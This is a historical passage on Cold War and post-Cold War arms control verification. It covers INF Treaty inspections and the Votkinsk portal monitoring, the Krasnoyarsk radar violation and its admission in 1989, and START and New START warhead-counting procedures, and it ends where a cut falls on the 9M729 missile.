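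### How the inspections worked

The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, describes them in detail.

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | When it took place |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the opening declaration was true | Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | Throughout the three years allowed for destruction |
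| Close-out | Whether a listed site had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of the owner's notice |
| Short-notice | Whether banned items were at a listed site, open or closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five |
| Portal monitoring | What left one missile plant in each country | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

For a baseline inspection, a team of up to ten flew to Moscow or to a second entry point in Siberia. The team leader named the site between four and 48 hours after landing. The Soviets then had nine hours to get the team there, regardless of distance, according to the copy of the Inspection Protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists. To observe an elimination, inspectors had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving, since surprise was unnecessary.

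At the site, the hosts handed over a diagram showing the position of every item that the treaty covered. The inspectors had 24 hours to check it. They could post people at the exits, patrol the perimeter and stop any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They could also look inside any building or container big enough to hold a covered item. They could measure anything smaller to confirm its size but could not open it, which helped the hosts keep small secret devices hidden.

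The protocol protected other secrets too. Escorts examined the team's equipment on arrival and could impound anything not needed for the inspection. Only the hosts could take photographs, as under the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. If the inspectors and their escorts could not settle a question on the spot, they recorded it in a report that both sides signed. Each government, rather than its inspectors, then decided whether the other country was keeping the treaty.

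Crews eliminated solid-fuel missiles by blowing them up or burning out their motors, and they cut up cruise missiles. During the first six months, each country could also destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them. The owner first removed the nuclear device and the guidance system from each missile and kept them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that the United States wanted to avoid the serious difficulties of verifying that warheads had been destroyed. The treaty therefore reduced the number of missiles but not necessarily the number of warheads.

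### The inspection record

In January 1988 the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency, which started with about 40 military staff and a few civilians in borrowed offices. Its first team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Soviet Belarus, on 1 July, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. In 1987 the United States had carried out only one inspection under the Stockholm agreement.

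The baseline inspections took 60 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 items. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites, and the extra one was probably the missile plant at Votkinsk, which had portal monitoring instead of a baseline inspection.

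Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who interpreted on 34 inspections, had expected formal visits and was surprised by how hard the Soviet hosts tried to show the inspectors everything. Some of the soldiers were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after for years, but she never heard one call the treaty a bad decision. Her hosts had prepared carefully and knew the visits mattered to Moscow, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Soviet officers thought in private, though better evidence that orders to cooperate had reached the bases.

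The destruction began in Kazakhstan, where a Soviet officer shouted "Fire!" and four SS-12 missiles exploded together while American inspectors watched through binoculars. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch* reported that Western anti-nuclear activists also attended as invited observers. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991. By the end of that month, it had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors observed each elimination at the Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

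In the first three years, each country used all 60 of the short-notice inspections it was allowed. Over the full 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. This record is strong evidence that the declared missiles existed in the declared numbers and that both countries destroyed them. It is much weaker evidence that neither country kept undeclared missiles.

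Foreign officers began searching working Soviet missile bases eight months before the contested elections of March 1989, while the Communist Party still held a monopoly on power. Compared with the Stockholm agreement or the seismic stations, the INF Treaty is better evidence that intrusive verification can come before democratic change. But the Soviet Union was much less closed in 1988 than in 1986, so the treaty does not show that a state could accept such inspections without any political loosening.

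### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Once both sides had agreed to ban production, American negotiators thought they no longer needed to monitor missile factories. But in October 1987, Soviet negotiators told them that the first stage of the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile then in production, was hard to tell apart by eye from that of the banned SS-20. They proposed that Americans monitor the gates of Votkinsk, the plant that had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25.

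*A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from National Academies Press, credits American insistence for the arrangement that let inspectors live beside one of the main Soviet missile plants. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency agrees that the idea was originally American but says the Soviet side revived it. If so, a government that had refused foreign inspectors for forty years was now inviting them in. It may have wanted to protect SS-25 production, since every SS-25 would have raised suspicion without a way to tell it apart from banned missiles.

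In return, the United States let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its Pershing II missile. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not go inside.

At Votkinsk, railcars carried the SS-25 out in a sealed canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the canister and railcar were similar in size and weight to the SS-20's. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by their stages. The SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 metres long. The treaty allowed the SS-25 to have only one stage that resembled a stage of the SS-20, so inspectors could accept a similar first stage as long as the second was different.

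The check proceeded in steps:

1. The plant declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated whether it held a missile or stage of that size.
2. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they let it go.
3. If the plant had declared a missile, they measured the canister from outside and could take an X-ray image of the contents, which would show the length and diameter of the stages.
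4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside, although the missile had to stay in the canister.

The eight openings alone would have been a weak safeguard. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one of them was an SS-20. If inspectors chose eight canisters at random, they would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about two in three. These odds could deter large-scale cheating but not a single violation, which is why the United States wanted to X-ray every missile.

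Soviet inspectors at Magna had the simpler job of looking for any missile stage or cargo at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they checked vehicles with a measuring tape and a fixed rod at a plant where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week.

A similar problem arose at bases, because the Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Inspectors there used neutron detectors, because an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so their canisters gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings from both missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a later reading that differed from the reference by more than 50 percent required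 the hosts to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings. Measuring only neutrons, and only from outside, probably revealed less about the warhead than the gamma-ray spectrum that Cochran's team recorded on the *Slava* that July.

The United States also checked compliance by satellite. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and move the missiles into the open, where satellites could see them.

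### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, took much longer to install than the rest of the equipment at Votkinsk. Soviet engineers had to build its housing, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. The two governments settled the general rules in December 1989, in a memorandum that also covered the monitoring equipment at Magna.

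In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised new objections about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the procedures for operating the scanner jointly and the safety of the X-rays. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already entitled him to use the scanner. On 1 March a missile left the plant by rail, and the Soviet side would not let him scan it. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed what to do.

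On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He asked for photographs and for the canister to be opened, and the hosts opened it. Two more missiles left that day without being X-rayed, although inspectors measured their railcars by hand. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

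Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's history. The breach was serious because inspectors could no longer be certain what had left the plant. But the damage was limited, since the dispute concerned three railcars and the Americans saw inside one of them. The treaty's checks overlapped, so inspectors could still rely on measurements and canister openings when the scanner was unavailable. Both governments also had reason to settle quickly because they were negotiating a much larger treaty on strategic weapons.

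### Missiles outside the declaration

Neither country could inspect sites that the other had not listed. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director said the treaty did not guarantee that the Soviet Union would be unable to hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Inspectors could not rule out a few hidden missiles, but these would have been hard to keep usable because the treaty banned test flights and closed the training and repair sites. Inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States withdrew over a banned Russian cruise missile.

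The best-known gap concerned the SS-23, the missile whose inclusion had angered the Soviet military. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that its army had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then acknowledged that they did too. The Soviet government said it had transferred the missiles before it signed the treaty. The American government accused it of bad faith for not mentioning them.

The Soviet defence was consistent with the treaty's wording. Each country had declared only the missiles it possessed on 1 November 1987, not those that already belonged to an ally. American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but they had no right to search those countries' own army bases. The United States had insisted on keeping allies' weapons out of the treaty to protect West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles. But those missiles were public knowledge,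 and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had publicly promised to dismantle them, whereas the Soviet Union's allies had kept theirs secret.

Political change probably explains the timing of the disclosure. Communist rule in East Germany and Czechoslovakia had collapsed in the last months of 1989, and East Germany disclosed its missiles in the same month that it held its first free election. The old governments had said nothing about the missiles in the two years after the treaty was signed, but their successors revealed them within months. This evidence is circumstantial, since a government may also admit a secret because it expects someone else to find out. But none of the hundreds of successful inspections had brought the missiles to public notice first, and neither had American satellites or, despite glasnost, Gorbachev's government.

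## The Krasnoyarsk radar: detecting and admitting a violation

The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, had an antenna 86 metres high, so the Soviet Union could not hide it as East Germany hid its SS-23 missiles. American analysts found it half-built in satellite photographs in July 1983, at a location the ABM Treaty did not allow. Soviet officials denied the violation for six years, admitted it to their parliament in October 1989 and began to demolish the radar in 1990. Satellites, Soviet openness and American pressure all contributed, and enough documents survive to distinguish their effects.

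### Why the location mattered

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which left both superpowers open to retaliation, but each still needed radars to warn it of an attack. A large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once, can give this warning. If it stands inland, it can also predict where incoming warheads will land and direct interceptors at them, a task known as battle management.

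The negotiators separated the two uses by location. Article VI(b) of the treaty allows each party to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as quoted in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo from Nitze and Timbie to Shultz.

The rule also gave each side time to react. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained that radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. An inland radar could therefore be the first sign that a country was preparing to defend its whole territory. Interceptors gave less warning because a country could build and store them indoors.

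The Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979 (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). It was part of a planned ring of early-warning radars and was meant to close a gap in the north-east. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, who worked on Soviet arms control policy, later explained the choice of site in a book summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal radar would have had to be somewhere like Noril'sk, in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site, mainly to save money.

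As former insiders, Savel'yev and Detinov had some reason to present the violation as a way to save money rather than as preparation for a missile defence, but the CIA reached the same conclusion from outside during the dispute. The military gain was also small. Podvig points out that the only American missiles that could exploit the gap were on submarines in the Pacific, and these were unsuitable for a disarming first strike.

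Soviet officials told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty did not require space-tracking radars to be on the border. Their explanation was partly true, because the Soviets also planned to use their early-warning radars to track satellites.

### What satellites could settle

Soviet builders had probably been working on the radar for two to two and a half years before the Americans noticed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that photographic satellites could identify an object four feet across, but that cloud and long northern nights delayed the discovery. Cloud also covered the receiver building in the first usable image.

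The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report named after a nearby settlement, set out the evidence the following January. The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across eastern Siberia. The analysts also compared the tilt of its antennas with that of other Soviet radars:

| Radar | Tilt of the antenna faces | Use, as the analysts judged it |
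|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk and similar new radars | 20° | Early warning of missiles |
| Older satellite-tracking radars | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | Following objects across the whole sky |
| Two radars near Moscow | 25° | Battle management |
| Pushkino, north of Moscow | 30° | Guiding interceptors |

The antennas at Krasnoyarsk all had the same shallow tilt, which counted against the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The tilt was weaker evidence against a battle-management role, because the difference in tilt was only five degrees.

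The Pentagon continued to stress the more alarming possibility. Richard Perle argued that such radars were the foundation of any nationwide defence, while CIA officials thought this one could give early warning of an American attack, as The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported. According to Hoffman, the CIA's internal assessment, *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986), correctly concluded that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet early warning, and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. The government did not declassify the assessment until 2000, so the public argued about the radar's purpose without the best American analysis.

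Article VI(b) banned inland radars for early warning, the less threatening of the two suspected uses, so anyone who rejected the claim that the radar was for space tracking had to conclude that it was illegal. Prominent supporters of arms control, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, said publicly that it was. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists had called the dispute a question of how to interpret Soviet intentions, which was true of the danger the radar posed but not of the violation. In February 1987 the US Senate voted 93 to 2 to call for the radar's dismantling, according to one of Reagan's reports on Soviet compliance. Two months later *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a picture of the site from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, so people no longer had to rely on American intelligence for evidence.

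### A private admission and a public visit

By then Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose papers Hoffman used, had gone through Robert Gates's speech of November 1986 claim by claim and conceded the point. In a note of 24 December, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar did contradict Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the country's interior. He added that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about space and disputed them.

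In September 1987 Velikhov brought three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff and two scientists to the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that no Westerner had been there before. In four hours they saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought back concrete samples. The visitors thought the workmanship so poor that an American inspector would have condemned the building. They saw no protection against a nuclear blast and judged that the radar was at least two years from completion.

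The hosts nevertheless repeated that the radar was for tracking satellites, more than eight months after Katayev's note. The delegation announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", presumably because nobody could yet have used it. The visitors thus reached a more lenient verdict than the analysts who had only satellite images. They had gone to look at the construction, but the violation lay in the radar's position and the direction it faced.

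The visit provided evidence against the Pentagon's theory, although some of it was weak. Several visitors thought a battle-management radar would have been underground, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* objected that radars work badly underground because the signals bounce off the walls. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the congressional staff, concluded that the radar was most likely for early warning, and not very efficient even at that. The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" towards openness but still demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar.

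### Moscow looks for a price

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop construction for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough. Work may not have stopped at once. An American statement the following August mentions only a slowdown, and one newspaper later dated the halt to October 1988.

The Big Five, the Soviet bodies whose heads jointly prepared arms control decisions for the Politburo, made the next move. On 21 November 1987 six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and the heads of the KGB and the defence ministry, signed a memo that the National Security Archive has published in translation as *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested offering to freeze work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the United States did the same at a disputed radar in Britain and agreed to talks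 about its radars. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, a promise that would have held back Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

The six officials dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, but did not say the same about the Krasnoyarsk radar. They also did not say outright that the radar was illegal.

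The Soviets turned to their last resort within eight months. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar in return for nine or ten more years of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Reagan administration refused to make concessions in return for correcting a violation.

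The two governments reviewed the treaty every five years, and the third review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Over lunch that day, Karpov told William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong location. According to the State Department's record, he suggested a series of alternatives to demolition. Soviet engineers could fit baffles that confined the beam to space tracking, and American inspectors could check them, or the two countries could run the station together. Karpov also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way.

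Burns turned down every version. The Soviets could convert a modified radar back far faster than they could build a new one, so the United States would lose the years of warning that the treaty was supposed to provide. The review ended on 31 August without a joint statement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that the United States could not conclude a treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood, and that it might declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify a response in kind. The Soviet statement the next day, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), blamed the Americans for ignoring Soviet concerns and reducing the review to one demand.

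Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in September, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and said that scientists from several countries could decide which equipment to remove. Shultz asked whether the centre would replace the radar or use it. He said the problem would remain if any part of the phased-array radar did. At one point Shevardnadze asked Shultz to "imagine" that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Ten months earlier, Shevardnadze had signed a memo that proposed terms for dismantling the radar.

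Nitze and Timbie said that both antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, but that power supplies and support buildings might stay. Soviet negotiators wanted to take down only the face of the transmitter antenna and keep its building. In October the government handed the station to the Academy of Sciences without acknowledging a violation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported.

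When Gorbachev had lunch with Reagan in New York that December, Shultz remarked that the translation of Gorbachev's speech that day had used the word "dismantle". Gorbachev confirmed it and called it another victory for Shultz, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the lunch. Reagan's staff saw nothing new in the Soviet position, and they were right to be cautious. Soviet officials had for months used "dismantle" to mean something less than demolition.

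### The counter-charge about Thule

Soviet negotiators complained in turn about two large American phased-array radars, one already built at Thule in Greenland and the other under construction at Fylingdales in England. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. Shultz and Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, answered that both sites had radars when the treaty was signed, and that the treaty allowed each country to keep and modernise such radars.

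Shevardnadze accepted that modernisation was legal, but Karpov argued that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 had been a phased array, and that the new ones far exceeded the treaty's threshold for large radars. He said the Americans could legally have built them in Connecticut. His legal argument was serious, because replacing an old radar with a much more capable type stretches the meaning of "modernise". But the American radars were too far from the United States to manage a defence of its cities, so they posed little of the danger the rule was meant to prevent. The United States had also not disguised their purpose.

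Shevardnadze offered to drop the matter if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation. Shultz was unenthusiastic, and told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". It was an awkward reply from a government demanding inspections elsewhere, but he had a point, because both sides knew what stood at Thule. They disagreed about what the treaty allowed, which an inspection could not settle.

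### The admission of October 1989

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to George Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. Shevardnadze brought the letter to the United States. At Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he told James Baker that the radar was for early warning and that the builders had chosen the site for convenience and cost. Their joint statement of 23 September, in *Lettre datée du 25 septembre 1989, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Baker and Shevardnadze 1989), announced that the radar would be completely dismantled. The Soviet side repeated its concern about the radars in Greenland and Britain but no longer made dismantling its own radar depend on the US response.

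American pressure explains this decision better than Soviet openness does. The United States had tied the radar to the strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted, and had rejected every arrangement that would have left the buildings standing. At the same meeting, Shevardnadze dropped the demand that the treaty depend on limits to missile defence, so the radar was one of several obstacles Moscow was removing. But pressure had achieved nothing between 1983 and 1986, and it later succeeded because Gorbachev wanted the treaty enough to overrule the officials who opposed demolition.

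The joint statement did not require Moscow to admit the violation, but Shevardnadze did so a month later, on 23 October, in his first speech to the Supreme Soviet, a new parliament chosen from the congress elected that spring. He called the station a violation of the ABM Treaty "the size of an Egyptian pyramid", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw Pact* (1989), and condemned the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech. In *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989), he argued that foreign policy works only if a state also lives by its declared values at home.

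In the speech, Shevardnadze was less candid about the delay. He told the deputies that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out and that it had taken time to learn "the whole truth". This may be true in the narrowest sense. Ustinov had died in 1984, and Gorbachev's ministers may not have known at first how he had chosen the site. Also, no document shows that Shevardnadze read Katayev's note.

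But he did not need the history of the decision to know that the radar broke the treaty. The Americans had told his government where it stood and which way it faced, and both facts were easy to check. He signed the November 1987 memo that set out the American charge and proposed terms for dismantling the radar. Hoffman calls his claim dubious. The documents suggest that the leadership knew by late 1987 at the latest, and spent most of the next two years trying to get something in return for dismantling it.

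Glasnost therefore had a limited part in ending the violation. Under it, the Soviets let Americans into the building in 1987 but repeated the old cover story about space tracking, and they confessed publicly only after deciding to dismantle the radar. The confession still mattered, because a later Soviet government could not easily return to the cover story, and because a minister had told elected deputies that their state had broken a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that American officials first saw evidence of demolition only in late May 1990, eight months after Gorbachev's promise.

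## START and New START: strategic arms inspections from 1991 to 2026

Once the Soviet Union had agreed to demolish the radar, the two governments could finish a much larger treaty. George Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It covered the weapons each country could use to strike the other from long range: land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. Less than three weeks later, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

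START took effect on 5 December 1994. Gorbachev's government had held some trial visits and missile exhibitions, but it never had to admit the treaty's own inspectors. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited the Soviet strategic weapons, admitted them instead. Russia is the most relevant of the four to the question of political change, because its political system closed again under Vladimir Putin while American inspectors kept visiting its missile bases.

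### Why counting was harder than banning

The INF Treaty had banned all the missiles it covered, but START let each side keep up to 1,600 missiles and bombers, with up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Finding a missile was therefore not enough to show a violation. Inspectors had to know how many missiles each side had and how many warheads each missile carried. Satellites were more useful for tracking silos and submarines than missiles on trucks and trains or spare missiles in storage.

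The negotiators simplified warhead counting by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile. Each Soviet SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads, whatever it actually carried. Inspectors only had to check that a missile did not carry more than its assigned number. The rule for bombers was cruder, counting a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

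Under START, each side declared its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and dimensions, and reported changes. American teams began checking the opening declarations in March 1995. After that, each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The treaty had twelve types of inspection, including checks on the destruction of weapons and on new or closed sites. As under the INF Treaty, inspectors could not search wherever they liked. Even "suspect-site" inspections applied only to listed plants where a side might secretly assemble mobile missiles.

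Under separate rules for mobile missiles, launchers on trucks had to stay in restricted areas of up to five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each, unless they were out for a permitted reason such as maintenance or an exercise. This left satellites with few places to watch. After a big exercise that scattered the launchers, the other side could visit a base and count those that had returned. Each mobile missile also carried a permanent serial number. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number, or two missiles with the same number, would have had evidence of a hidden stock.

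American monitors stayed at the gates of Votkinsk, where they had lived since 1988 under the INF Treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* gave them the right to confirm the number and type of missiles leaving a plant, and to check that no others left with them. If the opening declaration could be trusted, the Americans could calculate the number of missiles by adding those the plant had shipped to those declared at the start, then subtracting those launched or destroyed. Any missiles beyond that total would have to have been hidden before the count began or built somewhere else.

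The last tool was telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. They can show, for example, how much weight the missile lifts and how many warheads it releases. START required both sides to broadcast these signals unencrypted in nearly all tests, and then to hand over the tapes with the information needed to read them. If a country had assigned three warheads to a missile and then practised releasing six, the other side could have found out from the tapes.

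### A second treaty with a less open Russia

START expired on 5 December 2009, and the Americans left Votkinsk after more than 21 years. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010, the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). For fourteen months, neither treaty gave either country a right to inspect the other's strategic weapons.

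Putin was prime minister when Medvedev signed, but he remained the country's dominant politician and returned to the presidency in 2012. The new treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with a deadline of February 2018 for reaching those numbers. It kept some of START's tools and dropped others:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
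| Sites open to American inspectors | 70, in four countries | 35, in Russia |
| Warhead check | No more than the number assigned to the missile type | The actual number declared for that missile |
| Test telemetry | Nearly every test flight | Up to five launches a year |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors | Notice before certain missiles left the plant |
| Mobile missiles | Separate limits and restricted areas | No separate limits |
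| Serial numbers | On mobile missiles | On all missiles and heavy bombers |

New START reduced inspections from 28 a year to 18, but inspections per site rose from 0.40 a year under START to 0.51, an increase of less than a third. Supporters of New START argued that inspections had not really been reduced. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, as saying that there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. Mullen's claim holds only if each of the ten inspections at operating bases counts as two, because it gathered information that had taken two visits under START. Counting them this way is fair as a measure of the information gathered, but each inspection could still surprise only one base.

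The United States lost a valuable check when it gave up its factory monitors. Only Russia was still building mobile missiles, so Russian officials regarded the monitoring as one-sided, and the United States settled for 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the plant. However, Russia disclosed more about its warheads than before. START had let inspectors confirm that a missile carried no more than a set number of warheads. Under New START, Russian officers told visiting American inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check.

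### One warhead count, from notice to report

Under New START, this was a Type One inspection. The procedure below comes mostly from the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, and the example is an American visit to a Russian silo base.

1. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, but does not say which base it wants to see. The team flies to an agreed airport, where the hosts examine its equipment.
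2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base. Within another hour the base must freeze. No missile may leave, nor any closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Closed silo doors stay closed, and crews may not start adding or removing warheads.
3. At the base, the hosts state how many warheads each deployed missile carries. The team chooses one missile. Its silo stays frozen until the inspectors reach it, and the rest of the base can go back to work.
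4. The inspectors compare the silo's coordinates with the declared ones, using a satellite receiver that the hosts supply. They normally watch from within 50 metres as the door opens, and the hosts show them that no vehicle leaving the area contains a warhead.
5. The hosts can take the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, to a separate building. Inspectors follow it without losing sight of the vehicle. They search the building first, in case a substitute is waiting there, and then watch or seal the exits.
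6. Out of the inspectors' sight, the hosts remove the outer shroud and put covers over the warheads.
7. Each inspector gets up to 15 minutes to look at the covered warheads from no more than five metres away and count them.
8. The inspectors then search the building and the space under the shroud for any warhead that the hosts might have set aside. Both sides record the result in a report, along with any disagreement they could not settle.

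The covers hid the warheads' design but left their number visible. In 2005 the State Department complained that some Russian covers, and the way crews fitted them, had prevented START inspectors from being sure how many warheads a missile carried. New START's rules let inspectors examine the covers before the hosts put them on, and measure the rigid ones.

A front section may also hold objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, they had to satisfy the inspectors, and they could do so with a neutron detector. They first took two readings of the natural background and set the threshold at the average plus four times its square root. With an average background of 100 counts, for example, an object passed if it gave no more than 140. Random variation would almost never put a non-nuclear object above the threshold, but a plutonium warhead close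 to the detector should exceed it easily.

As under the earlier treaties, the hosts took any photographs. They now used a digital camera of at least ten megapixels, and the inspectors checked that the prints were in focus.

Ten such inspections a year could not catch every extra warhead. If a country with 400 deployed missiles secretly added a warhead to 20 of them, ten random counts would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If it added a warhead to 200 of them, the chance would be above 99 percent. An extra 200 warheads might matter beside the treaty's limit of 1,550, but 20 hardly would. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, made a similar case to senators in July 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported that he expected inspections to deter cheating because each side knew the other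 had a good chance of noticing discrepancies.

### Nine years of inspections

Under New START, each country could make ten Type One inspections a year and eight Type Two inspections, which went to sites without deployed weapons, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists 14 American and 12 Russian inspections by October 2012, with some months of the treaty's second year still to run. The two countries made 328 inspections before the visits stopped in March 2020. Full quotas for both over nine years would come to 324, so they used nearly every inspection allowed. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

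Russia became a much more closed state during those years. In 2012 it began forcing organisations that received foreign money to register as "foreign agents", and in 2014 it annexed Crimea, which brought Western sanctions. None of this stopped the inspections. Shortly before the treaty's first ten years ended, Putin and the new American president, Joe Biden, extended it for five more. The extension took effect on 3 February 2021, the day after a Moscow court sent Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition leader, to prison.

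An inspection system can outlast the political opening in which it began. Strategic arms inspections continued for eight years after Russia's closing if it is dated from 2012, or about fifteen years, interrupted by the gap between the treaties, if it is dated from 2004, when Putin abolished the direct election of regional governors. This is better evidence than the INF Treaty's record, because INF inspections ended in 2001, before most of the closing had happened.

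However, Putin stopped some of the inspections he inherited. In December 2007 Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and had its own inspections. Russian officials said the treaty favoured an enlarged NATO. Russia kept the nuclear treaty and its inspections, which gave it equal access to American bases and the same limits as a richer rival. Since the same government made both choices, self-interest explains the difference better than Russian politics does.

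The nuclear record also included disputes. To meet New START's limits by 2018, the United States had modified some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted. Russia said its inspectors could not confirm that the changes were irreversible, and the United States said it had met the treaty's requirements. They argued about this for years in the commission that oversaw the treaty, while inspections continued.

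### The missile that inspectors never saw

In the same period Russia developed the 9M729, a cruise missile that launches from a truck and flies low like a small aircraft. The United States said the missile broke the INF Treaty. Its legality depended on whether it could fly more than 500 kilometres.

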